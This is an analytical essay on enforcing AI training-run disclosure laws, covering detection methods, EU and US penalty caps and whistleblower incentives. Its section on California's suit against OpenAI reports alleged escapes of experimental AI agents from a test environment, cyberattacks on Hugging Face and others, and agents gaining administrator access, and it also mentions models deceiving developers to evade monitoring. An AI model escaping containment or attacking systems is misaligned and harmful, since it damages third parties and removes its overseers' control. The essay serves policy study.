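Both methods fail when a developer owns its data centre, and they are less trustworthy when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. Jurisdiction is a further problem for the Commission. Erben and colleagues say that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and they find it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand cloud companies' data at all. Developers can also split their work so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could probably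 detect this if cloud companies shared their records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training.

### Finding the chips

If no cloud company is involved, a regulator can start by using chip sales, company announcements, building permits and satellite pictures to help identify who has large clusters. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. About 3,200 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, so Meta's purchase was enough for more than a hundred runs of that size at once. Knowing who has large clusters helps a regulator decide which companies to question, but it isn't evidence that any of them broke a rule.

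The map of AI chips would also have gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 300 training runs at once, each of 10^25 operations.

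Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the 3,200 chips that could cross the EU threshold in three months would draw only about 4 megawatts, while the roughly 32,000 needed to reach 10^26 operations in the same time would draw about 42 megawatts. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing the higher threshold than the lower one. A determined owner might still disguise a large site, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis.

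At a known site, an electricity meter might show whether training is taking place. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Answering users' questions does not produce this pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. Using five-minute samples, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

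This is the closest thing to a detection rate for undeclared runs, and it is encouraging. Even when the simulated operator used the best hiding method found, at least 87 per cent of runs were detected over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small training experiments, that method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Seferis and Fist estimate that training a frontier model costs around $100 million. If the compute increase were the same at that scale, hiding from the meter would cost the invented developer at least $93 million, more than twice its $40 million gain.

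But the 96 per cent is not a value of p, because it comes from simulated data and assumes that the regulator knows about the site and has a meter there. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. Even if the meter detected a large training job, the regulator would still have to establish whether the job crossed the threshold and whose it was. A five-minute test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day at a site where no training was under way, so the regulator should rely on the longer test.

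### Clues from the model and from people

Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a regulator can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test results, without access to the developer's secrets or chips. A model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest deserves an investigation, but the developer may have found a better training method. If improved algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, an estimate based on models from eighteen months earlier will be about four times too high. The method also doesn't work for an unreleased model unless the regulator can test it.

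Insiders can know things that no outside measurement reveals, such as the purpose of a run and whether managers chose not to report it. They may also have the messages and logs that a regulator needs to prove its case. The chance that someone comes forward depends on legal protection, rewards and the number of people who know. If 200 employees know about a hidden run and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If only 20 know, it falls to about 10 per cent. The real figures could be lower because colleagues share the same loyalties and fears. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing programmes unclear for much the same reason, and that of staff interviews unclear because the people who know may lie successfully.

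### Combining the methods

A regulator doesn't have to choose one method. If the methods work independently and have chances d₁, d₂ and so on of discovering a run, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…

Suppose cloud records would reveal 30 per cent of hidden runs, a map of clusters 20 per cent and insiders 10 per cent. If these sources are independent, together they would miss 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 per cent, of the runs and reveal the other half. With the earlier figures of a 50 per cent chance of proving the case and an 80 per cent chance of collecting the fine, p is about 20 per cent, and the fine has to exceed about $200 million.

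The trouble is that the methods often fail in the same places:

| Method | Rented chips | Developer's own data centre, known to the regulator | Data centre unknown to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Yes | No | No |
| Map of clusters | Shows capacity only | Shows capacity only | No |
| Electricity meter | If installed | If installed | No |
| The model's performance | After release | After release | After release |
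| Insiders | If they talk | If they talk | If they talk |

Suppose none of the three methods in the example can find half of all hidden runs, perhaps because a small, loyal team carries them out at unknown sites. To find 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all hidden runs, the methods must find 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the remaining half. Together they find 81 per cent of that half, which is 40 per cent of all hidden runs instead of 50. The fine must therefore exceed about $250 million. Adding more methods with the same blind spot could not raise discovery above 50 per cent. If developers know about the blind spot, more of them will use it.

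Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of checks for international agreements: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblowing programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so together they could be very reliable. But whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same people, and in 2025 many of the technical layers did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

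According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. If each method had a 30 per cent chance of discovering a hidden training run, a regulator would need seven independent methods to meet that benchmark.

### Are audits really rare in this field?

Annual audits of every known developer remain affordable even if the number of models grows quickly, because one audit of a company's computing records can cover all its models. Erben and colleagues' projections for various dates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. For known developers, the probability of detection, p, depends mostly on how thorough the audits are.

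A thorough audit has to account for all the compute a developer had, including any not used for declared runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If auditors can account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 6 × 10^25 or so is enough for six undeclared runs at the EU threshold of 10^25. To rule out even one, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent. With a threshold of 10^26, about 92 per cent would be enough. Utilisation estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two or three are too imprecise for this, so auditors need detailed logs or meters.

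Better audits would still help a lot. In the running example, p is only 20 per cent even if the regulator audits every developer, because audits find half of violations, they produce enough evidence to prove half of those, and the regulator has an 80 per cent chance of collecting the fine. If deeper audits found 90 per cent of violations and produced enough evidence to prove 80 per cent of those, p would rise to about 58 per cent. The fine needed to deter the invented developer would fall from $200 million to about $70 million.

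None of this helps with a company the regulator has never heard of. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 3,200 chips would draw between 0.1 and 10 megawatts. If 5,000 sites could hold that many chips, auditing them at $1 million each would cost $5 billion, compared with $20 million for the twenty known developers.

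The regulator would need a cheap way to narrow the list of 5,000 sites. If one site hid a run, even a very good test, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would flag about 50 innocent sites along with, at best, the guilty one. A flag would therefore be poor evidence for a fine, but it would be a good reason for an audit, and the regulator might be able to afford about 50 of those. Electricity meters could perhaps provide such a test if governments had them installed at every site. Without meters or something equally cheap, the chance of discovering a run by an unknown company depends largely on whether someone who knows about the run discloses it.

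## Would the penalties in today's AI laws deter a firm from hiding a training run?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York set maximum penalties for AI developers. For the hypothetical developer, with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is 600 times California's. But even a large penalty can deter the developer from hiding a run only if hiding it violates the law that sets the penalty.

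### The maximum penalties

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It has had this power since August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The same maximum applies to a provider that answers the Commission's questions falsely or not at all, so Article 101 covers under-reporting as well as undeclared runs. The €15 million figure sets the cap only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it raises the cap from €3 million to €15 million.

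California's cap is far lower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, including publishing a transparency report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

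New York's RAISE Act punishes nearly the same list of failures, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) also reports a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing disclosures. The daily penalties would take about 110 years to add up to the invented developer's $40 million gain.

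Both states considered much higher caps. California legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, among several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) still shows the older text with the $10 million figure.

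California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such a penalty grows with the size of the run, but not necessarily with the gain from hiding it. For a $100 million run, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, both less than the invented developer's gain. For a $1 billion run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million, giving break-even detection probabilities of 40 and 13 per cent.

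A proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and up to $3 million a day for later ones. Illinois has also passed legislation, SB 315.

### Which penalties reach a hidden run

Only the EU's penalty clearly applies to the training run itself. Andrš argues that the Act may cover even models that a company keeps to itself, but that reading is untested, and a developer fined for an unreleased model would surely challenge it.

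The state penalties depend on what the developer does with the model after training:

| What the developer does with the model | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it and puts it aside | Must notify | No filing about the run |
| Uses it only inside the company | Must notify, probably | Must summarise any assessment of the risks of internal use, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
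| Makes it available to others | Must notify | Must publish a transparency report |

The middle row matters most, because a developer can gain a lot from a model without releasing it, for example by using it to write software or help with research. Like New York's law, SB 53 requires a summary, normally quarterly, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment might claim that it has nothing to summarise. But under SB 53 the developer must also publish a framework that describes how it manages the risks of internal use, and must comply with it. If the developer promises in its framework to assess every powerful model before staff use it widely, skipping an assessment is a violation.

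A large developer that hides a run and then uses the model internally may owe California a penalty, but a small one. If each missing quarterly summary counted as a violation, the developer would have to miss forty, or ten years' worth, before the maximum penalty equalled its gain. In New York it would have to miss fourteen, or three and a half years' worth, if the first counted at $1 million and each later one at $3 million. Both calculations assume that the state is certain to catch the developer and that a court imposes the maximum every time. If the probability of detection, p, is 5 per cent, the expected penalty in California would not equal the gain until the developer had committed 800 violations.

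California's legislators chose to keep information about internal models from the public. The Assembly committee's analysis lists removing internal risk assessments from public disclosure among the changes that narrowed the bill. The summaries are confidential, so journalists, rivals and outside researchers can't tell when one is missing. The state can tell only if it has some other reason to think the model exists.

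### No federal penalty has replaced them

Congress has not changed any of this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The federal government has put more effort into limiting state laws than into writing its own. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement about when federal rules override state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

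The closest thing to a federal law is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that covers developers training models above 10^26 operations. The July 2026 version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November, the bill's co-author Lori Trahan announced a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, though she had not released the full text. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also add disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

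For hidden runs, federal disclosure requirements probably matter more than whether Congress overrides state laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act tomorrow, a developer would have almost exactly the same reason to hide a run as it has today, because those laws don't require it to report the run. A federal duty to disclose how a company uses AI to build AI could cover internal models that no American law now requires companies to disclose. Whether it deterred anyone would depend on the size of the penalty and the probability of detection (p).

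### The break-even probabilities

The table below shows the break-even detection probability, G/C, for each maximum penalty at two levels of gain. The first is the invented developer's gain of $40 million. The second is $0.5 million, which a developer might save in staff time and legal advice by not preparing a report. The figures hold only if the penalty applies to the violation, which is often untrue for the state laws. "None" means that the gain exceeds the maximum penalty, so the penalty would not deter the developer even if the regulator caught every violator.

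| Maximum penalty | Cap for the invented developer | Break-even probability, gain of $40 million | Break-even probability, gain of $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 6.7% | 0.08% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None | 50% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | None | 50% |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | None | 17% |
| RAISE Act as passed, first violation | $10 million | None | 5% |
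| RAISE Act as passed, one later violation | $30 million | None | 1.7% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation, 200 days | $200 million | 20% | 0.25% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation, 200 days | $600 million | 6.7% | 0.08% |

The EU's cap comes close to deterring the invented developer. With p at 5 per cent, the maximum fine costs it $30 million on average, so it still gains $10 million by hiding the run. If a regulator audited every known developer and so raised p to 20 per cent, the expected fine would be $120 million, three times the gain. If California and New York each collected $1 million on top of the European fine, the break-even probability would fall only from 6.67 to 6.64 per cent.

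The EU's cap is 3 per cent of revenue, so the break-even probability is the gain as a share of revenue, divided by 3 per cent. The invented developer gains 0.2 per cent of its revenue, which gives 6.7 per cent. A developer with the same gain but revenue of $5 billion would face a cap of $150 million and a break-even probability of 27 per cent. The richest laboratories are therefore the easiest to deter, unless their gains grow as fast as their revenue.

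Which year's revenue the Commission uses also matters when revenue is growing quickly. In EU competition cases, it normally uses the year before the decision, not the year before the violation. If it does the same under the AI Act, a slow investigation could make the fine larger. If the invented developer's revenue had doubled by then, the cap would be $1.2 billion and the break-even probability 3.3 per cent.

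The actual fine would also probably be below the maximum. Ireland's record GDPR fine on Meta was about 1.1 per cent of revenue under a cap of 4 per cent, or a little more than a quarter of the maximum. The same fraction of the AI Act's cap would be about $165 million for the invented developer. The break-even probability would then be 24 per cent, and even auditing every developer would not be enough unless the audits also became more thorough. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and respect proportionality, so a late notice about a harmless model would be unlikely to draw the maximum. The EU's Court of Justice can also reduce the fine, and it has already rejected large penalties for mere failures to declare.

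New York's proposed daily penalty would bring an American cap into the same range as the EU's, but only after several months. The cap would also depend on when the developer's duty to file began. Suppose training takes 100 days, the developer uses the model internally for another 100, and the state discovers everything on day 200. If the developer had to file at the start of training, the cap at $1 million a day would be $200 million. If it had to file only on deployment, as with today's transparency report, the cap would be zero. Moving the duty to the start of training would therefore matter more than the choice between $1 million and $3 million a day.

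The two columns of results show that neither the states' original caps for a single violation nor their present ones would deter the invented developer, so conceding a 90 per cent cut changed nothing in that case. The cut matters for a developer that would save $0.5 million by not filing. To deter such a developer, the state had to penalise just over one violator in twenty under the $10 million cap, but it has to penalise more than half under the $1 million cap. Few regulators achieve that rate when nobody outside the firm knows about the violation.

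### When a low cap is enough

Supporters of the state laws can reasonably reply that a gain of $40 million doesn't apply to SB 53. In its analysis, the Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no particular safety standard. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that has written the document anyway saves almost nothing by leaving it off its website. If the saving is $20,000, a $1 million cap deters the violation whenever p exceeds 2 per cent, and a missing web page is among the easiest violations to detect.

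A developer caught hiding a model could also lose customers and staff, and these losses can begin as soon as the violation becomes public, before the regulator proves its case or collects anything. In the running example, an audit finds the hidden run with a probability of 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, but the developer pays a fine only 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that every discovery becomes public and costs the developer R in lost business, and that the fine is $1 million. Hiding the run doesn't pay if

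0.125 × R + 0.05 × $1 million > $40 million,

so R has to exceed about $320 million, or 1.6 per cent of the developer's annual revenue. A loss of that size is quite possible for a company that sells to banks and governments. For the developer that saves only $0.5 million by not filing, R has to exceed just $3.6 million.

The industry also worries about state laws, but more about their number than the size of their fines. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at the event Keith covered that inconsistent rules burden small companies most and could lead some to withdraw their services from certain states. A company that breached fifty similar laws could owe fifty penalties for one mistake. Low caps keep that total manageable, but even fifty maximum penalties of $1 million would exceed the gain of a company like the invented developer by only $10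 million.

Critics see the capped penalties as a fee. The invented developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even a developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the penalty to apply, earns it in less than 18 hours. A company that treats the penalty as a cost of doing business can budget for the whole amount. Its managers can see from the published maximum how little they have to lose, much as parents in Haifa may have learned from the fine how little would happen if they came late.

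The disagreement is mostly about how much a firm gains from silence, and the critics are right about the firms whose disclosures matter most. Most of that gain comes from avoiding what a report would reveal or trigger, so it is large mainly for a developer that skipped its safety tests or got bad results. A low cap on penalties can persuade honest firms to finish their paperwork on time, but these few developers have much more to gain by hiding a training run.

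Reputation can't fully make up for this. A firm's reputation suffers only if the violation is discovered, so a lower chance of discovery weakens this deterrent as well as the fine. If a more discreet team cut that chance from 12.5 to 2 per cent, the loss needed to deter the hypothetical developer would rise from $320 million to about $2 billion, a tenth of its revenue. And if rivals had similar secrets, customers would have no better alternative.

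The developer's other legal risks are a better argument for the low caps. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, so its $1 million cap applies only to penalties under SB 53. California's first large case over a frontier developer's conduct relies on older laws of this kind.

### Complaints and questions

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nongovernmental group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the dispute was over what the framework required at that level. OpenAI said that it had complied. The Midas Project could do no more than complain, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

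The dispute shows a weakness in penalising companies for breaking rules that they write themselves. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. With fines capped at $1 million, that risk probably has little effect on what developers promise. A much larger cap would deter more violations of existing frameworks, but it would also encourage companies to make those frameworks vaguer.

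In Europe, the Commission has started with requests for information, which Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to send to providers. It can't tell from a reply alone whether a provider is lying, but a request makes hiding a run more awkward. A developer that has only failed to notify can say that it misread the rules or miscounted its compute. Once the Commission asks for a list of every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the developer has to admit the run, refuse to answer or lie, and refusing or lying is a separate violation. If the Commission could impose the maximum fine for both the missing notice and the false answer, the invented developer's cap would double to $1.2 billion and its break-even probability would fall to 3.3 per cent. Judges might well treat the two as one deception and object to fining it twice. Even without a second fine, a false written answer would make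 it much easier to prove that the developer acted intentionally.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it was the first suit by a state over cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out on their own. Although the case concerns the safety of OpenAI's testing rather than a failure to disclose a training run, it is the best available evidence of how a government penalises a frontier developer for conduct inside the company.

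The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the main incident, in July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from a research environment that should have contained them, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, removed safeguards that its public models have, and falsely assured the public that it kept the tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on databases, informational websites and foreign government systems, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. No court has ruled on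 these allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains, and a public nuisance is conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. SB 53's definitions may help explain the choice. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion of damage from one incident. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that injures nobody and costs its victim a few million dollars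 could fall outside all of these definitions, in which case the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up its profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

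OpenAI rejects the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading laboratories have found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The comparison has some basis, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its strengthened safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

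#### How the incidents came to light

The state did not discover the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California followed with a subpoena in the autumn.

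Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency. But according to the complaint, it later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that California claims this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

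IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are ones the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that many may have been minor. Dividing the number of public incidents by 80 would not give a detection probability for violations, because losing control of an agent in a test isn't necessarily illegal. Still, the figure suggests that a developer's voluntary disclosures can omit much that it will admit when a state with subpoena powers asks.

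Even the subpoena produced limited information, if the state's account is right. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General claims the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. The complaint alleges that the company handed over publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint, and a court may have to decide which account is accurate.

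A hidden training run would be harder to discover than any of these incidents. Hugging Face had reason to investigate because somebody had broken into its systems, and its own records showed the attack. Outside researchers could find traces the agents had left on other websites. A model trained and run inside one company's data centre may leave no such traces. However, a company can lose control of an agent without noticing, but it can't train a model with 10^26 operations by accident, so a developer that hides a run will have a weaker excuse if the regulator finds it.

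#### What the penalties would amount to

At $2,500 per violation, the total civil penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state may count differently. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and California courts have sometimes treated each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. A million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant, far above any penalty in the AI laws, though constitutional limits on excessive penalties would still apply.

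The older laws can produce a penalty large enough to deter, but mainly when a company has dealt with the public. Even if detection were certain, the state would need to prove more than 8,000 violations by each of the two defendants to outweigh a gain of $40 million. That might be feasible against a company that advertised false safety claims to its users. A developer that trained a model in secret and made no claims about it would have misled few people or none, and the court might find only one or a few violations. Disgorgement could take the $40 million, but when p is 5 per cent, that threat hardly reduces the developer's expected gain.

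## What can raise the chance of detection without more inspectors?

When p is 5 per cent, the invented developer is better off hiding its run than disclosing it, whichever of the current penalty caps applies. More audits would raise p, but some people and companies already know much of what an auditor would look for. The developer knows what it trained, its engineers know who ordered the run, and a cloud company may have billed the developer for the computing. The law can give them reasons to tell the regulator, or at least make it riskier for them to keep quiet.

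### A lower penalty for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add one option to Becker's model. A violator can report itself and pay a certain penalty, r, or keep quiet and pay the full fine, F, with probability p. It reports if

r ≤ pF.

If the regulator sets the penalty for self-reporting, r, slightly below the expected fine, pF, every violator comes forward. Violators still expect to pay almost as much as before, so almost nobody becomes more willing to break the rule. The discount for reporting is about (1 − p)F, which is largest when detection is rare. With a fine of $880 million and a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $44 million, so a developer that has hidden a run would report it to settle for $43 million. Even with this 95 per cent discount, a developer that would gain $40 million from hiding a run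 has no reason to do so, because the penalty is larger than the gain.

The regulator benefits because it doesn't have to audit the firms that report themselves. Suppose it can do five audits a year and four of its twenty developers have hidden runs. Once those four have reported, the five audits cover the remaining sixteen firms. The audit rate rises from 25 to 31 per cent, and the chance of detection, p, rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent. Kaplow and Shavell add that the saving is larger when audits are prone to error, since the regulator then needs more audits to deter the same firms.

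The penalty for a self-reported violation can also be too low. If r were $10 million, the developer could hide its run, collect the $40 million, then report the run and still be $30 million ahead.

In the model, a violator that reports pays r and nothing else. A developer that files a late notice also has to do the safety work it skipped. Suppose that this work costs $30 million, that the other $10 million of its gain came from finishing early, and that it would have to do the work if it were caught, too. It then reports only if

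r + $30 million ≤ p × (F + $30 million).

| Fine if caught | Expected cost of keeping quiet, with p at 5% | Highest penalty at which the developer would report |
|---|---|---|
| $880 million | $45.5 million | $15.5 million |
| $600 million (the EU's cap) | $31.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $165 million (the same share of the cap as Meta's GDPR fine) | $9.8 million | None |
| $1 million (SB 53's cap) | $1.6 million | None |

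In the last row, the state would have to pay the developer more than $28 million to come forward. Even a developer with no safety work to catch up on would save only $50,000, on average, from a complete pardon. A discount is a share of the expected penalty, so it is worth almost nothing when that penalty is tiny. But if thorough audits raised p to 20 per cent, a developer facing the EU's cap would pay up to $96 million to settle.

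The offer in the second row doesn't deter a developer from hiding its run, because one that hides the run and later reports it and pays $1.5 million still comes out $8.5 million ahead. The offer is still useful because the European Commission would learn that the model exists and could require the safety work, which is most of what a duty to notify is for. The AI Act sets no fixed discount for late notices, but the Commission could publish one at very little cost.

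Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where violators are unlikely to be punished. Some violators underestimate the penalty or don't realise that they have broken a rule, while others know that they are especially hard to catch. This last group limits how many hidden runs self-reporting can reveal. A developer with a p of 1 per cent would not report itself at any of the fines in the table, so the firms that confess will mostly be those an audit would have caught. Their confessions still free auditors to look for the others.

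The discount for confessing should shrink as the regulator gathers evidence. In the running example, a regulator that has found a run has a 40 per cent chance of collecting a fine. If it still offered to settle for 5 per cent of the fine, developers would wait for the auditors to arrive before confessing.

### When several firms share a secret

Competition authorities can make a stronger offer because a cartel has several members. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member that confesses before an investigation starts. Each member then risks being reported by another member as well as being caught by the government.

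The effect of leniency on cartels is hard to test because nobody knows how many cartels exist. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, infers it from how the number of discoveries changes over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first, then fall later if it also deters new cartels from forming. The results for all American cartel prosecutions over a twenty-year span were consistent with both effects.

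Other evidence is mixed. Brenner, writing in the same year, found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, although his data covered little of the period after an important 2002 reform. Laboratory experiments generally find that fewer cartels form under leniency, but in some of them the remaining cartels charge higher prices. Most of the theory also assumes that an authority pursues its other cases as hard as before, even when confessions take up its staff's time.

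A single company can hide a training run, so there may be no accomplice to race against. The law could create one by making cloud companies liable for concealing very large customers. Suppose that the developer and its cloud company each face a fine of $500 million. The developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cloud company will confess, and that a confession would lead to a fine four times out of five. Its chance of paying becomes

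0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

That is four times the original p, and it raises the expected fine from $25 million to $100 million. A developer that owns its data centre has no such partner, but its employees could still report it.

### What an insider stands to gain

American law pays insiders in two main ways. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC gives a whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected if the information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the federal government's behalf for defrauding the government, and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. In fiscal year 2018, these suits recovered $2.1 billion, and whistleblowers received $301 million.

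The best-known evidence that such rewards work comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than the auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences between the industries. Whistleblowers who won suits under the Act collected $46.7 million on average.

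These shares cover only the frauds that came to light, so they don't measure how often employees who know of a fraud report it. The consequences of speaking up suggest that many don't. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Critics object that large awards encourage baseless accusations. In the first version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. One likely reason is that people who sue under the False Claims Act lose the time and money they put into a case if it fails. Polinsky and Shavell raise a separate worry, that a reward open to everybody draws too many people into hunting for violators, much as too many boats chase the same fish. Employees seldom have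 to hunt, because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work.

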